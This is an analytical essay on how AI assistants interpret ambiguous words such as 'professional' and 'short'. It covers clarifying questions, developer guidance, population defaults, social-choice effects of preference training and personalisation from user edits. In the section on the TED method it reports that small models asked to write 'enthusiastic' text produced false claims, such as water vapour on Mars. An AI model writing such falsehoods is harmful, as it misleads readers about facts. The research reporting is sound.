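Minimising the average loss seems reasonable for everyday writing, where small losses even out over many requests. It is less convincing for rare disasters, which a user may want to avoid even if the precautions leave her worse off on average. The other four premises are each false to some degree.

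Without measurements of how often users mean each sense of "professional", the assistant has to estimate. A rough estimate is good enough when mistakes do little harm, because guessing with a note is the best option over a wide range of probabilities. A note also limits the damage from overconfidence. If the assistant estimates a 0.9 probability that the user means "formal" and the true probability is 0.5, guessing silently leads to an average loss of 5 rather than the expected 1, while guessing with a note leads to an average loss of 2.5. Before an irreversible action, the assistant has to distinguish 95% confidence from 98%, which it probably can't do for an adjective.

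The assistant's list of possible meanings may also be incomplete. For example, the user may only mean "free of typing errors" by "professional", while the assistant has assigned probabilities only to other meanings. A multiple-choice question won't reveal this unless it lets her give an answer that isn't listed.

**Users who can answer.** Some users have no settled reading, and others will simply repeat that they want the email to be professional. Let *a* be the probability that a question gets a usable answer, and suppose that the assistant guesses silently when it doesn't. The expected loss of asking is then

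*Q* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*M*.

In the first case, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 5(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the user gives a useful answer, so asking is better than guessing silently only if *a* is above 0.6. When a misreading causes a loss of 100, *a* only has to be above 0.06. It is therefore worth asking before an irreversible action even if most users give useless answers.

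A user who hasn't settled on a meaning may also pick an option more or less at random and then dislike the result. She might find it easier to react to a draft. Sometimes there is nobody to ask. OpenAI wants clarifying questions only in interactive settings. When a program will use the output directly, the assistant should go ahead despite some ambiguity.

Suppose that a question causes 1 unit of inconvenience for half of users and 9 for the other half, who are on the phone between meetings. The average is 5, the same as for silent guessing in the first case, so a rule based on averages would not favor either. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would ask the first and guess for the second, which would lower the average to 3.

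Adding up users' losses also assumes that a lost minute matters equally to everyone. The problem is smaller for a single user, who can say whether she would rather answer a question or risk needing a second draft. But the choice also affects Dana, who has to read the email, and the calculation counts her reaction only if it harms the user. OpenAI does ask the assistant to favour approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user.

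A question that isn't worth asking for one email can be worth asking for several. If the user needs ten similar emails and the assistant remembers her answer, the question puts a burden of 3 on her once. Ten guesses with notes would put a total burden of 25 on her if the assistant learned nothing from her corrections, and asking would already be less of a burden by the second email. The advantage shrinks if the assistant remembers corrections too. Remembering also has risks, since she may want warmth for colleagues and formality for clients.

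Questions can also make later questions less useful. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may get them into the habit of confirming everything. If so, a question before an irreversible action protects them less. An assistant can ask less often by combining several uncertainties in one message. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks once whether all this is right.

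These objections apply more to calculating consequences precisely than to comparing them at all. An assistant doesn't need numbers to recognise that the wrong tone matters more in a sent email than in a draft.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's October 2025 guidance is close to the expected-loss rule. It tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble a question would cause. The assistant should first look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. OpenAI also suggests replacing trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct.

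Three of its examples show where it draws the line:

- **A Valentine's card.** A user wants help with a card for her husband. The assistant should ask whether it should be romantic, funny or both, and whether she wants to mention any special memories. OpenAI rejects a generic card because it "would not really advance the conversation".
- **Colleges in Rochester.** A user asks about popular colleges there. The assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts asking which Rochester as a mistake.
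- **Code translation.** A developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and asks for nothing but valid code. The assistant should not ask where the code will run. In OpenAI's model answer, it assumes a common environment, Node.js, and says so in a comment inside the code.

Expected loss explains all three cases fairly well. No single kind of card is very likely to be right, and the assistant can't guess the couple's memories. With Rochester, one guess is much more likely to be right than the others, and the user can correct it in a few words. The developer may have no chance to answer a question, but the assistant can still add a note without breaking the required format.

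None of the three says much about words that people understand differently. The card is partly a matter of taste, but much of what the assistant lacks is factual. OpenAI's example of a request to make code "more efficient" comes closer. The assistant asks whether the user means time or space, which are two senses of the same word, but both are easy to name and measure. The developer has also told the assistant to ask when a question is ambiguous.

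For the assistant's own tone, OpenAI takes "professional" to mean courteous, neither too casual nor stuffy, and like a colleague rather than a close friend. This covers how the assistant talks to users, but it doesn't settle what a user wants when she asks for a professional email. In one example, a user wants a resignation letter that is "professional" but shows frustration about missed promotions. In OpenAI's preferred response, the assistant brings up the user's savings goals before drafting anything, so it never has to interpret the word. On length, OpenAI lists reasons for longer and shorter replies but gives no figure for "short".

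OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The company organised the new version around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The assistant therefore has to find out more about each user, because OpenAI settles fewer questions of style.

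Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. If a user asks for a balanced overview of a tax proposal, the model should not slant it towards her presumed politics. "Balanced" could still mean equal space for both sides or space in proportion to the evidence.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes changes under which a model should cover the possible interpretations of an ambiguous question where it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The model may also consider what a user would want on reflection, but it must not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". By the same logic, if there is a 90% chance that a user wants a formal email, the assistant has reason to draft one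 but should still give the user a chance to object.

OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects, but users can now explicitly override the principle of controlling them, which neither users nor developers could do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

The new version also has guidance on using context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed. The change may well be legitimate, but a wrong payment could do far more harm than an unnecessary question. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult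 cases. The bank details example may be one of them, since almost anyone would want to be asked.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The essay example limits what Claude may change, but two editors who both leave the content alone can still disagree about which version flows better.

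None of this guidance gives the assistant a reliable way to recognise a word that people understand differently. An assistant will ask or state an assumption only if it notices that the request is unclear, and it may not notice if it has considered only one reading. When it does notice, OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to assume that users' goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". But if reasonable users are split 50%, 30% and 20% between three readings of a word, half of them want something other than the most common reading.

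## Using the reading most people have

Under a population default, an assistant gives a word the same reading whoever uses it. In the earlier example, 50% of people took "professional" to mean formal, 30% brief and 20% warm, so the assistant would write a formal email for everyone who asked for a professional one. It doesn't have to ask the user anything or know anything about her. But somebody has to decide whose readings count and how to combine them, and either decision can change the default.

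### Whose readings count

Courts have a similar problem when two parties disagree about what a contract means. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts survey large representative samples and adopt the meaning a majority supports. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues would treat a term as ambiguous if the survey has no clear winner. An assistant could do the same, and reserve its default reading for words on which most people agree. With the invented figures used earlier, guessing silently is better than asking only if more than 70% of users share the reading.

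The result of a survey depends on who answers it. Analysis Group's *How To Interpret A Contract?* favours surveying consumers similar to those the contract binds, so that the contract's legal meaning matches what its intended audience understands. Adams Drafting's *Should Contract Provisions Mean What Most People Think They Mean?* discusses a rival idea from John Coyle, who asked lawyers how they wanted courts to interpret clauses about which law governs a contract. Coyle endorses following the majority of lawyers, who write the clauses, although it is their clients who are bound by them.

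Instructions to an assistant have a similar split, because the user writes them and someone else often reads the result. "Most people" could mean most speakers of the language, most users of the product, or most of the people who will read the text.

"Family-friendly" is a hard case for a service with users in many countries. Suppose a user in one country wants a family-friendly story for a school newsletter in another, and the adults in the draft drink wine at dinner. The draft would count as family-friendly to 55% of all speakers of the language and 80% of the service's users, but to only 15% of the parents who will receive the newsletter. An assistant that used the majority reading of either of the first two groups would keep the wine, while one that used the parents' reading would remove it. The parents' reading seems the best guess, since the user presumably doesn't want complaints.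 If she were writing for her own children, her own reading would matter most, even if most people disagreed with it.

A company can survey its own users more easily than the readers of every text. But if the service expands into new countries, the reading most of its users have may change, and the same instruction may start to produce a different story.

"Family-friendly" also covers several things. Suppose a third of users object only to alcohol, a third only to swearing and a third only to ghosts. Two thirds accept each of these, so a developer who followed the majority on each one would allow all three, and every user would object to a story that had all three. A strict default that excluded them all would be acceptable to everyone, and a user who found it tame could ask for something less strict. Strictness doesn't always help, though, because some users may object to a story about a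 child with two mothers, and others to an assistant that leaves such families out.

### Mode, median and mean

Even after we choose which population to consider, "what most people mean" can refer to several different rules. When people differ over a word's sense, the obvious rule is to use the most common reading (the mode), since senses such as formal, brief and warm can't be averaged. The mode minimises the number of users the assistant misreads, so it is the best choice if all misreadings are equally bad.

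When people differ over the degree a word implies, the assistant has more ways to choose a reading. Suppose five users want a "short" summary to be 50, 60, 80, 150 and 400 words long. No two agree, so there is no most common reading, but the assistant could use the median, or middle value, which is 80, or the mean, which is 148.

| Rule | Default length | What it minimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 80 words | The sum of the users' errors |
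| Mean | 148 words | The sum of the squared errors |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 225 words | The largest error for any user |
| Best coverage | 60–70 words | The number of users with an error above 20 words |

An error is the difference between the length a user wanted and the length she gets. The errors add up to 440 words if the default is the median, 80 words, and 508 if it is the mean, 148. Squaring the errors favors the mean because it gives much more weight to the user who wanted 400 words, and the mean reduces her error from 320 words to 252. If she had wanted 1,000 words, the mean would be 268 and the median would still be 80.

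Neither loss is very realistic, because a user may not notice an extra ten words. If each user accepts anything within 20 words of what she wanted, a 65-word summary satisfies three of the five. An 80-word summary satisfies two, and a 148-word summary satisfies only the user who wanted 150.

Users may also mind extra words more than missing ones, or the reverse. The default with the lowest total loss is 60 words if each extra word is three times as bad as each missing word, and 150 words if each missing word is three times as bad as each extra one. A summary read on a phone and one that replaces the full report might therefore need different defaults, even if the same people ask for both.

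The mean can also be a reading that hardly anyone has, as it is for "possible". The median can have the same problem, because when people split into two equal groups, it can fall anywhere between their readings.

### What ordinary preference training produces

A developer who never chooses a default still gets one from training. In the usual method, people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each output a score *r* that predicts these choices, generally with the Bradley–Terry formula:

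P(*a* is preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)).

The developer then trains the assistant to write outputs with high scores.

The reward model receives the prompt and the outputs but no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes differences in how raters understand their instructions, since a word such as "helpful" in the rating guidelines may mean different things to different raters.

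"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another output. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score.

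*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a reward model fits the data as well as it can, it gives higher scores to outputs with higher Borda counts, meaning higher actual average win rates. This is because the average win rate the model predicts for each output then equals the actual one, and raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate.

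The Borda winner can differ from most people's first choice. Suppose 55% of people rank the formal email to Dana first, the warm one second and the brief one third, while 45% rank warm first, brief second and formal third. The warm email wins the Borda count, although most people rank the formal one first.

| Email | Preferred to formal | Preferred to warm | Preferred to brief | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
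| Formal | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Warm | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Brief | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The warm email gets the highest score, although most people put the formal one first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives the warm email a score about 0.53 above the formal email's, so the reward model predicts that people prefer warm to formal 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. Everyone prefers warm to brief, which raises the warm email's score, and the model can't fit all three comparisons with one score per email.

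Whether this is a good outcome depends on how strongly each group feels. If the 55% would only slightly mind a warm email and the 45% would hate a formal one, warm is the better default. If the 55% would hate a warm email and the 45% would hardly mind a formal one, formal is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so training chooses warm in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the output with the highest average value from such comparisons alone.

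They also checked the theorem in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of people valued an option of 0.8 or above at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. They therefore penalised the options that divided people, even though those options had the highest average value.

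*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same tendency as a preference for broad second choices over what a majority strongly wants. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic complaint that Borda favours bland options. A bland compromise may be fairly safe when the word is "professional", but it could defeat the purpose when the user wants a "bold" slogan.

### How the details of training change the winner

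Handling the same comparisons differently can produce a different default. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the reward model. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, formal wins because it beats both of the others. If each of the five users who want a short summary prefers whichever length is closer to her own, the Copeland rule picks 80 words. Three of the five prefer 80 words to anything longer, and three prefer it to anything shorter.

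*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training also respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda result therefore does not describe every real system.

Near-duplicates can also change which output wins. Suppose the candidates are one formal email, one brief email and nine almost identical warm ones, and that people are evenly split between any two of the warm ones. Each warm email's average falls to 54.5%, just below the formal email's 55%, so the formal email wins even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is a practical concern because language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

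Real reward models can't score each output independently, because they use the same parameters to score every output. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can cause one simple kind of reward model to score an output below another that every rater likes less.

The next stage of training can exaggerate a small difference in scores. In the standard theory, training multiplies the assistant's original probability of writing an output by e^(*β* × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger *β* favours high scores more strongly. If the assistant was equally likely to write the warm and the formal email at first, a score gap of 0.53 makes the warm one about 1.7 times as likely as the formal one when *β* is 1, and about 200 times as likely when *β* is 10. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of almost equal size that prefer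 different answers. If nothing keeps the assistant near its original behaviour, training makes it give the slightly larger group's answer every time.

Preference training also determines which population's reading an assistant uses, often without anyone having considered the choice, because the assistant learns from the raters' readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

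### When a model's reading matches nobody's

A model may also have picked up a reading that isn't common in any population. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt looked for such cases in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. Their method, TED (thesaurus error detector), compares how words affect a model's writing with how people expect them to:

1. The model writes a text from a prompt that contains a word such as "enthusiastic". The researchers take the same prompt without the word and calculate what small change in the model's internal representation of it would make the enthusiastic text more likely. They average this change over 100 prompts, which gives a list of numbers for the word.
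2. They compare the lists for two words. If the lists point in nearly the same direction, the words have similar effects on the model's writing.
3. Annotators say whether they would expect a text to become more dishonest, for example, when someone edits it to be more enthusiastic. Three people judge each pair of words, and the researchers keep only the pairs on which all three agree.
4. They look for clashes, such as two words that have similar effects on the model although people would not expect one to bring about the other.
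5. To test a clash, they have the model write 100 texts with the word and 100 without it. GPT-4 then judges which text in each pair is, say, more dishonest.

With Llama 3 8B, the enthusiastic text was more dishonest in 97% of pairs. In one enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, the model wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the Martian atmosphere, possibly a sign of life. Humorous texts from the same model were more inaccurate in every pair, and witty texts from Mistral 7B were more disrespectful in 98% of pairs.

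The 97% is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't mean 97% of the enthusiastic articles contained falsehoods. A judge who must choose between two texts will pick the enthusiastic one about half the time even if both are equally honest. When the researchers chose pairs of words using only the annotators' expectations, the average for Llama was 48%. For pairs TED selected, the average was 80%, so the method seems to find real effects.

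The experiment's prompts also asked for extremes, such as a "maximally" persuasive text, and an ordinary request for an enthusiastic article might have milder side effects. GPT-4 was a reasonable but imperfect judge, matching the majority of three human annotators on 84% of 200 examples. The annotators were told to call a change unexpected if it made the text worse, which partly determined what counted as a failure.

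The two models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The ten annotators are also a narrow sample, and the researchers discarded every pair the annotators disagreed about, which removed the cases most likely to involve divergent terms. TED can therefore detect an effect that nobody wants, but it can't show whether a model that makes "professional" emails formal has chosen the most common reading. The enthusiastic articles may have been as enthusiastic as people wanted, but also dishonest.

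Models stay closer to people on probability words. Petridis and colleagues found that 19 models collectively ranked eleven expressions in the same order as people, although most models gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. When the models had to explain their answers, most became more consistent with themselves but differed more from each other. A user who changes assistants may therefore get a slightly different default reading.

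Asking a model what most users want is no substitute for asking users. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) compared models' predictions with users' stated expectations, which averaged 2.91 per user. The strongest of six models anticipated only about 40% of these, even when it could make many more predictions than there were expectations. Models were better at anticipating expectations about organisation and presentation than ones that required practical knowledge, so they may do somewhat better at predicting what users mean by words such as "short".

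### The case for a default and the misread minority

The main advantage of a population default is predictability. A user who gets about 80 words whenever she asks for a short summary soon learns to write "about 200 words" if that is what she wants. Two colleagues who share a prompt will get similar results. A developer can publish the default and test whether the assistant keeps to it. The assistant also never stops to ask what a word means, so the default works in automated tasks where nobody is available to answer.

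The most serious objection is that an assistant with a default misreads the same people every time. Suppose three users each ask for ten professional emails, and each misreading causes a loss of 10. If the assistant always writes formally, the user who means formal loses nothing, while the user who means brief and the user who means warm lose 100 each. An assistant that misread everyone at random half the time would cause about the same average loss across the 50–30–20 population but spread it evenly. A developer would need to measure errors by group to see the difference.

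The minority may also have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

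One defence of using the majority reading is that any default misreads somebody, and the burden may even out. A user in the minority on "professional" may be in the majority on "short" and "balanced". If unusual readings of different words are independent, most people will be misread on some words and understood on others. But the same people could be misread on one word after another if unusual readings come from a shared culture, profession or first language. Researchers can't tell which is the case from surveys of single words and would have to ask the same people about many words.

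The problem may also be hard to notice. Country and age explained little of the variation in what people mean by "likely", so the people the default doesn't fit may not belong to any group a developer would think to check. People who use a word in an unusual way often assume that others use it the same way, and may conclude that the assistant writes badly. If they stop using the assistant, the next survey of users will show even more support for the default.

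### Letting users override the default

The simplest remedy is a setting or standing instruction, such as "when I say professional, I mean brief". The default then applies only to people who haven't said otherwise. The minority still has to do the extra work, but only once. Over ten emails, the user who means brief loses 15 instead of 100. She loses 10 from one misreading before she realises what is wrong, and 5 from writing the instruction.

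Letting users override the common reading of a word helps least when they never find out that their own reading is unusual. An override can also give the wrong result when the task changes. For example, a user who has told the assistant that "professional" means "brief" may later write to a bereaved client, who might find a brief message cold.

### Choosing readings in proportion

An assistant could instead choose among readings at random, in proportion to how many people hold them. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking one person at random and following her first choice. If 50% of people take a "professional" email to mean a formal one, 30% a brief one and 20% a warm one, the assistant would write formal, brief and warm emails in those proportions, whoever asked.

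Every user would then sometimes get the reading she meant, but more users would be misread. The chance that a random user gets what she meant is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, compared with 0.5 if the assistant always writes formally. Even the users who mean warm, whom the rule is supposed to help, would be misread 80% of the time. The assistant would also be unpredictable, so users couldn't learn to adjust their wording. Random choice makes more sense when a user wants variety, such as when she asks for ten slogans.

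It also requires information that ordinary preference data doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues show that different populations can produce exactly the same comparisons. Suppose half of people rank the emails formal, warm, brief and the other half rank them brief, warm, formal. Every comparison is a tie, and nobody's first choice is warm. If half instead rank them warm, formal, brief and the other half brief, formal, warm, every comparison is still a tie, but nobody's first choice is formal. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of possible shares and choose probabilities that are at least roughly proportional. A developer could avoid the problem by asking people which reading they have in mind.

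Another rule, maximal lotteries, also sometimes chooses at random but doesn't protect minorities in the same way. It uses a random mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat in an average majority vote. In the earlier example with a 55–45 split, the formal email beats both others, so the rule always picks it. The rule chooses at random only when no single output beats all the others, as when majorities prefer formal to warm, warm to brief and brief to formal.

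### Defaults that make people speak up

Contract law also has rules for what happens when the parties leave something out. A majoritarian default fills the gap with what most parties would have wanted. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) argues that the law should sometimes choose a default that at least one party dislikes, to give that party a reason to state its wishes. This is called a penalty default or an information-forcing default. For example, American courts will generally fill in a reasonable price if a contract for the sale of goods omits it, but they won't enforce the contract if it omits the quantity, which gives the parties a strong reason to write the quantity down.

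The idea suits instructions in one respect, because the user knows better than the assistant what she wants. When she asks for a short summary, the assistant could start with 50 words, the shortest length any of the five users had in mind. Four of the five wanted more, but a 50-word summary takes only seconds to read, and the user can easily ask for a longer one. If the default were 400 words, she would have to read or skim far more before she could object.

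It is harder to find a default that works this way for "professional". A formal email looks finished, so a user who wanted warmth may send it without realising she had a choice. A deliberately poor email would make her say what she wanted, but it would waste the time of people who would have been happy with a formal one. If nearly everyone has to reply, the assistant might as well have asked a question. Contracting parties can also learn the rules from their lawyers before signing, whereas most users will discover an assistant's default only by using it. An information-forcing default is therefore most useful when users can judge the first attempt quickly and the assistant remembers their correction.

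## Inferring the reading from context

An assistant can infer what a word means from the task, the conversation or the user's past behaviour. It can then read the same word differently for different users, which a population default doesn't allow. If asked for a "professional" email, it might write a brief one for a user who always cuts greetings from her emails and a warm one for a user who is thanking a volunteer.

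Inference also differs from obeying a stated preference. If a user has written "when I say professional, I mean brief", the assistant doesn't have to infer what "professional" means. *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users choose from six labels, including "concise" and "playful", and a small classifier steers the model towards words that fit. On average, two automatic judges preferred its texts in 83% of comparisons with texts written without any preference, but in only 53% of comparisons with texts from a model that had simply been told the preference. Following a known preference therefore seems fairly easy, and the harder part is finding out what it is. Even a stated preference can be ambiguous, since two users who both choose "concise" may want different lengths.

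### A shared prior and a personal update

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model of how people learn what others mean by their words. People start with expectations about what a word means to people in general and adjust them for each person they talk to. A doctor, for example, should expect a colleague to understand "sclerotic aorta" but allow that a new patient might not.

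In their notation, Θ is what the community's members tend to mean, φₖ is what partner *k* means, and Dₖ is everything observed in conversation with that partner. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, then gives

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable the observations are if the partner has a certain meaning in mind. The other two form the prior, which is what the listener expected beforehand. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

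Suppose we know what share of the community uses each meaning of "professional", and a user wants a professional email to Dana. The assistant starts from the same 50–30–20 split as before, then recalls that the user deleted the pleasantries from an earlier draft. Suppose 80% of users who mean "brief" by "professional" would do that, but only 10% of the others would.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the deletion | Product | Posterior |
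| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Brief | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

To get the posterior, divide each product by their sum, which is 0.31. After one edit, "brief" is the best guess, although most users mean something else. With the invented losses used earlier, the assistant should still add a note about its reading, but the expected loss falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. A second deletion of the same kind would raise the probability of "brief" to 0.96, high enough for the assistant to act on that reading without a note. The 0.96 figure assumes that the two deletions are independent, but two cuts in one draft are not.

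The more users differ from one another, the more one observation should change the assistant's estimate of what a user wants. Suppose users want "short" summaries of 150 words on average, and one user cuts hers to 60. If users typically differ from the average by about 100 words, and each user's own preference varies by about 50 from one summary to the next, the best estimate for her next summary is 78 words, assuming both kinds of variation follow a bell curve. If users differed by only about 25 words, the best estimate would be 132, because the cut was more likely a one-off.

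If many users turn out to mean "brief" by a word, the assistant should also expect that meaning more often from a new user. Hawkins and colleagues' model therefore includes the population default as a special case, the reading the assistant uses before it has any evidence about the user.

### Conceptual pacts

People who keep talking with the same partner soon settle on shared wording. In the experiments that Hawkins and colleagues review, a speaker repeatedly describes the same unfamiliar figures so that a listener can pick them out. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. People who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand the shortened descriptions. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with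 the new partner.

When conversation partners settle on a shared way of thinking about a thing, they form what Brennan and Clark called a conceptual pact. They mark the pact by using the same terms, so wording varies much more between conversations than within one, as Brennan (1996) explains in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*. People can also keep to a pact after they no longer need it. In one of Brennan and Clark's experiments, speakers called an object "the shoe" until other shoes appeared beside it, then switched to "the pennyloafer". Many kept saying "pennyloafer" after the other shoes had gone.

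An assistant with memory can carry an agreed meaning from one session to the next. If a user has established that her professional emails should be brief, she will probably expect the next one to be brief too, and an assistant that forgets this makes her explain it again. The agreement doesn't cover a colleague who uses the same account. If she keeps asking for emails that are "professional and brief", the assistant shouldn't take "brief" as a request for something even shorter, because she may just be repeating the wording that worked.

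Brennan also reports that people often adopt a computer system's terms. If an assistant calls a draft "crisp" and the user likes it, she may ask for "crisp" next time, and they then share a meaning for the word. This gives the assistant some influence over how she describes what she wants.

The experiments made learning easier than most work with an assistant does, because after each round both partners saw which figure the speaker had meant and which the listener had chosen. Hawkins and colleagues note that without such feedback, people can only fall back on their prior expectations. A user who copies the draft into her mail program and rewrites it there gives the assistant no feedback.

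When both partners adapt, their understandings of a word can also move further apart. Suppose the user asks for a professional email, gets a formal one and cuts it down. The assistant learns that by "professional" she means brief, while she learns that the word produces formal emails. When she later wants a formal email, she asks for a "professional" one and gets a brief one. In Hawkins and colleagues' model, a speaker and a listener similarly learn from slightly different evidence after an error, and may form conflicting beliefs.

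### Which evidence to trust

Evidence is generally more reliable the closer it is to the present task. The assistant should start with the document and its audience because they are current and available even for a new user. A user whose draft opens with "Hey Dana" is less likely to want "Dear Ms Reyes", and a user writing to a court is more likely to want formality. But this evidence mostly narrows down what anyone would want in the situation. When two colleagues would send Dana different emails for the same purpose, the assistant also needs evidence about the particular user.

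Earlier turns in the conversation may state a relevant fact directly, such as that Dana reads her email on a phone, or only imply that something has changed. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study of nine models, the models adapted almost perfectly when a user said outright that a preference had changed. When only an event implied the change, they were right in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people. Some models worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it. Presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised accuracy by 52 points, so the lowest figures may not reflect everyday use. Still, an assistant may keep writing warm emails to a supplier after the user has mentioned that the two companies are in a lawsuit.

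#### Edits

An edit shows what the user rejected and what she wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses ways of learning from edits by treating them as preferences, examples to imitate or rewards. But a user may edit a text for reasons that have nothing to do with the instruction.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines how clinicians edited notes that an AI system had drafted from their conversations with patients, across 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. The researchers used a language model to split each revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that serve a single intention. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the drafting system's input didn't support. For example, the clinician might have known a recent test result that the system had never received.

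In the email to Dana, too, the user may have deleted "I hope the launch went well" for another reason, such as the launch being cancelled. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a reason that would make the user delete the line whether they meant formal, brief or warm. The likelihoods are then 0.88 for brief and 0.46 for each of the others, and the posterior for brief falls from 0.77 to 0.45. Brief is still the best guess, but only narrowly ahead of formal at 0.39.

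Jeong and colleagues also separate global edits, which would improve the note for clinicians in general, from personal ones, such as a preference for bullet points or certain abbreviations. They tested the distinction on summaries of 5,821 hospital admissions. Since real edits to such summaries are not public, they had a language model revise AI drafts to match the content and style of what the clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries but added unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and the personal ones before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided this problem.

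They wanted one model that would serve every clinician, so they treated personal edits as noise. To work out what this user means by "professional", an assistant needs those edits. It should still discard the unsupported ones, which reflect what she knew rather than how she reads the word.

There is less evidence from real users for everyday writing. Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how an assistant could learn a user's hidden preferences from repeated edits to emails and news summaries. But Jeong and colleagues point out that the edits were entirely simulated and not based on how people really edit. A simulated user with one fixed preference is probably easier to learn from than a person who is sometimes in a hurry.

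Even a stylistic edit can have several explanations. A user who replaces a formal email with a brief one changes its length, greeting and vocabulary at once, and any of these may have bothered her. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) discusses this problem for choices between two options. Common sense suggests that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names from early in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats every difference between the two as an equally plausible reason.

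Their method gets the common sense from a language model, which generates reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. The preference model then learns from a user's choices only along these dimensions. In experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, these dimensions predicted new choices better than randomly chosen ones did.

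#### Stored memory

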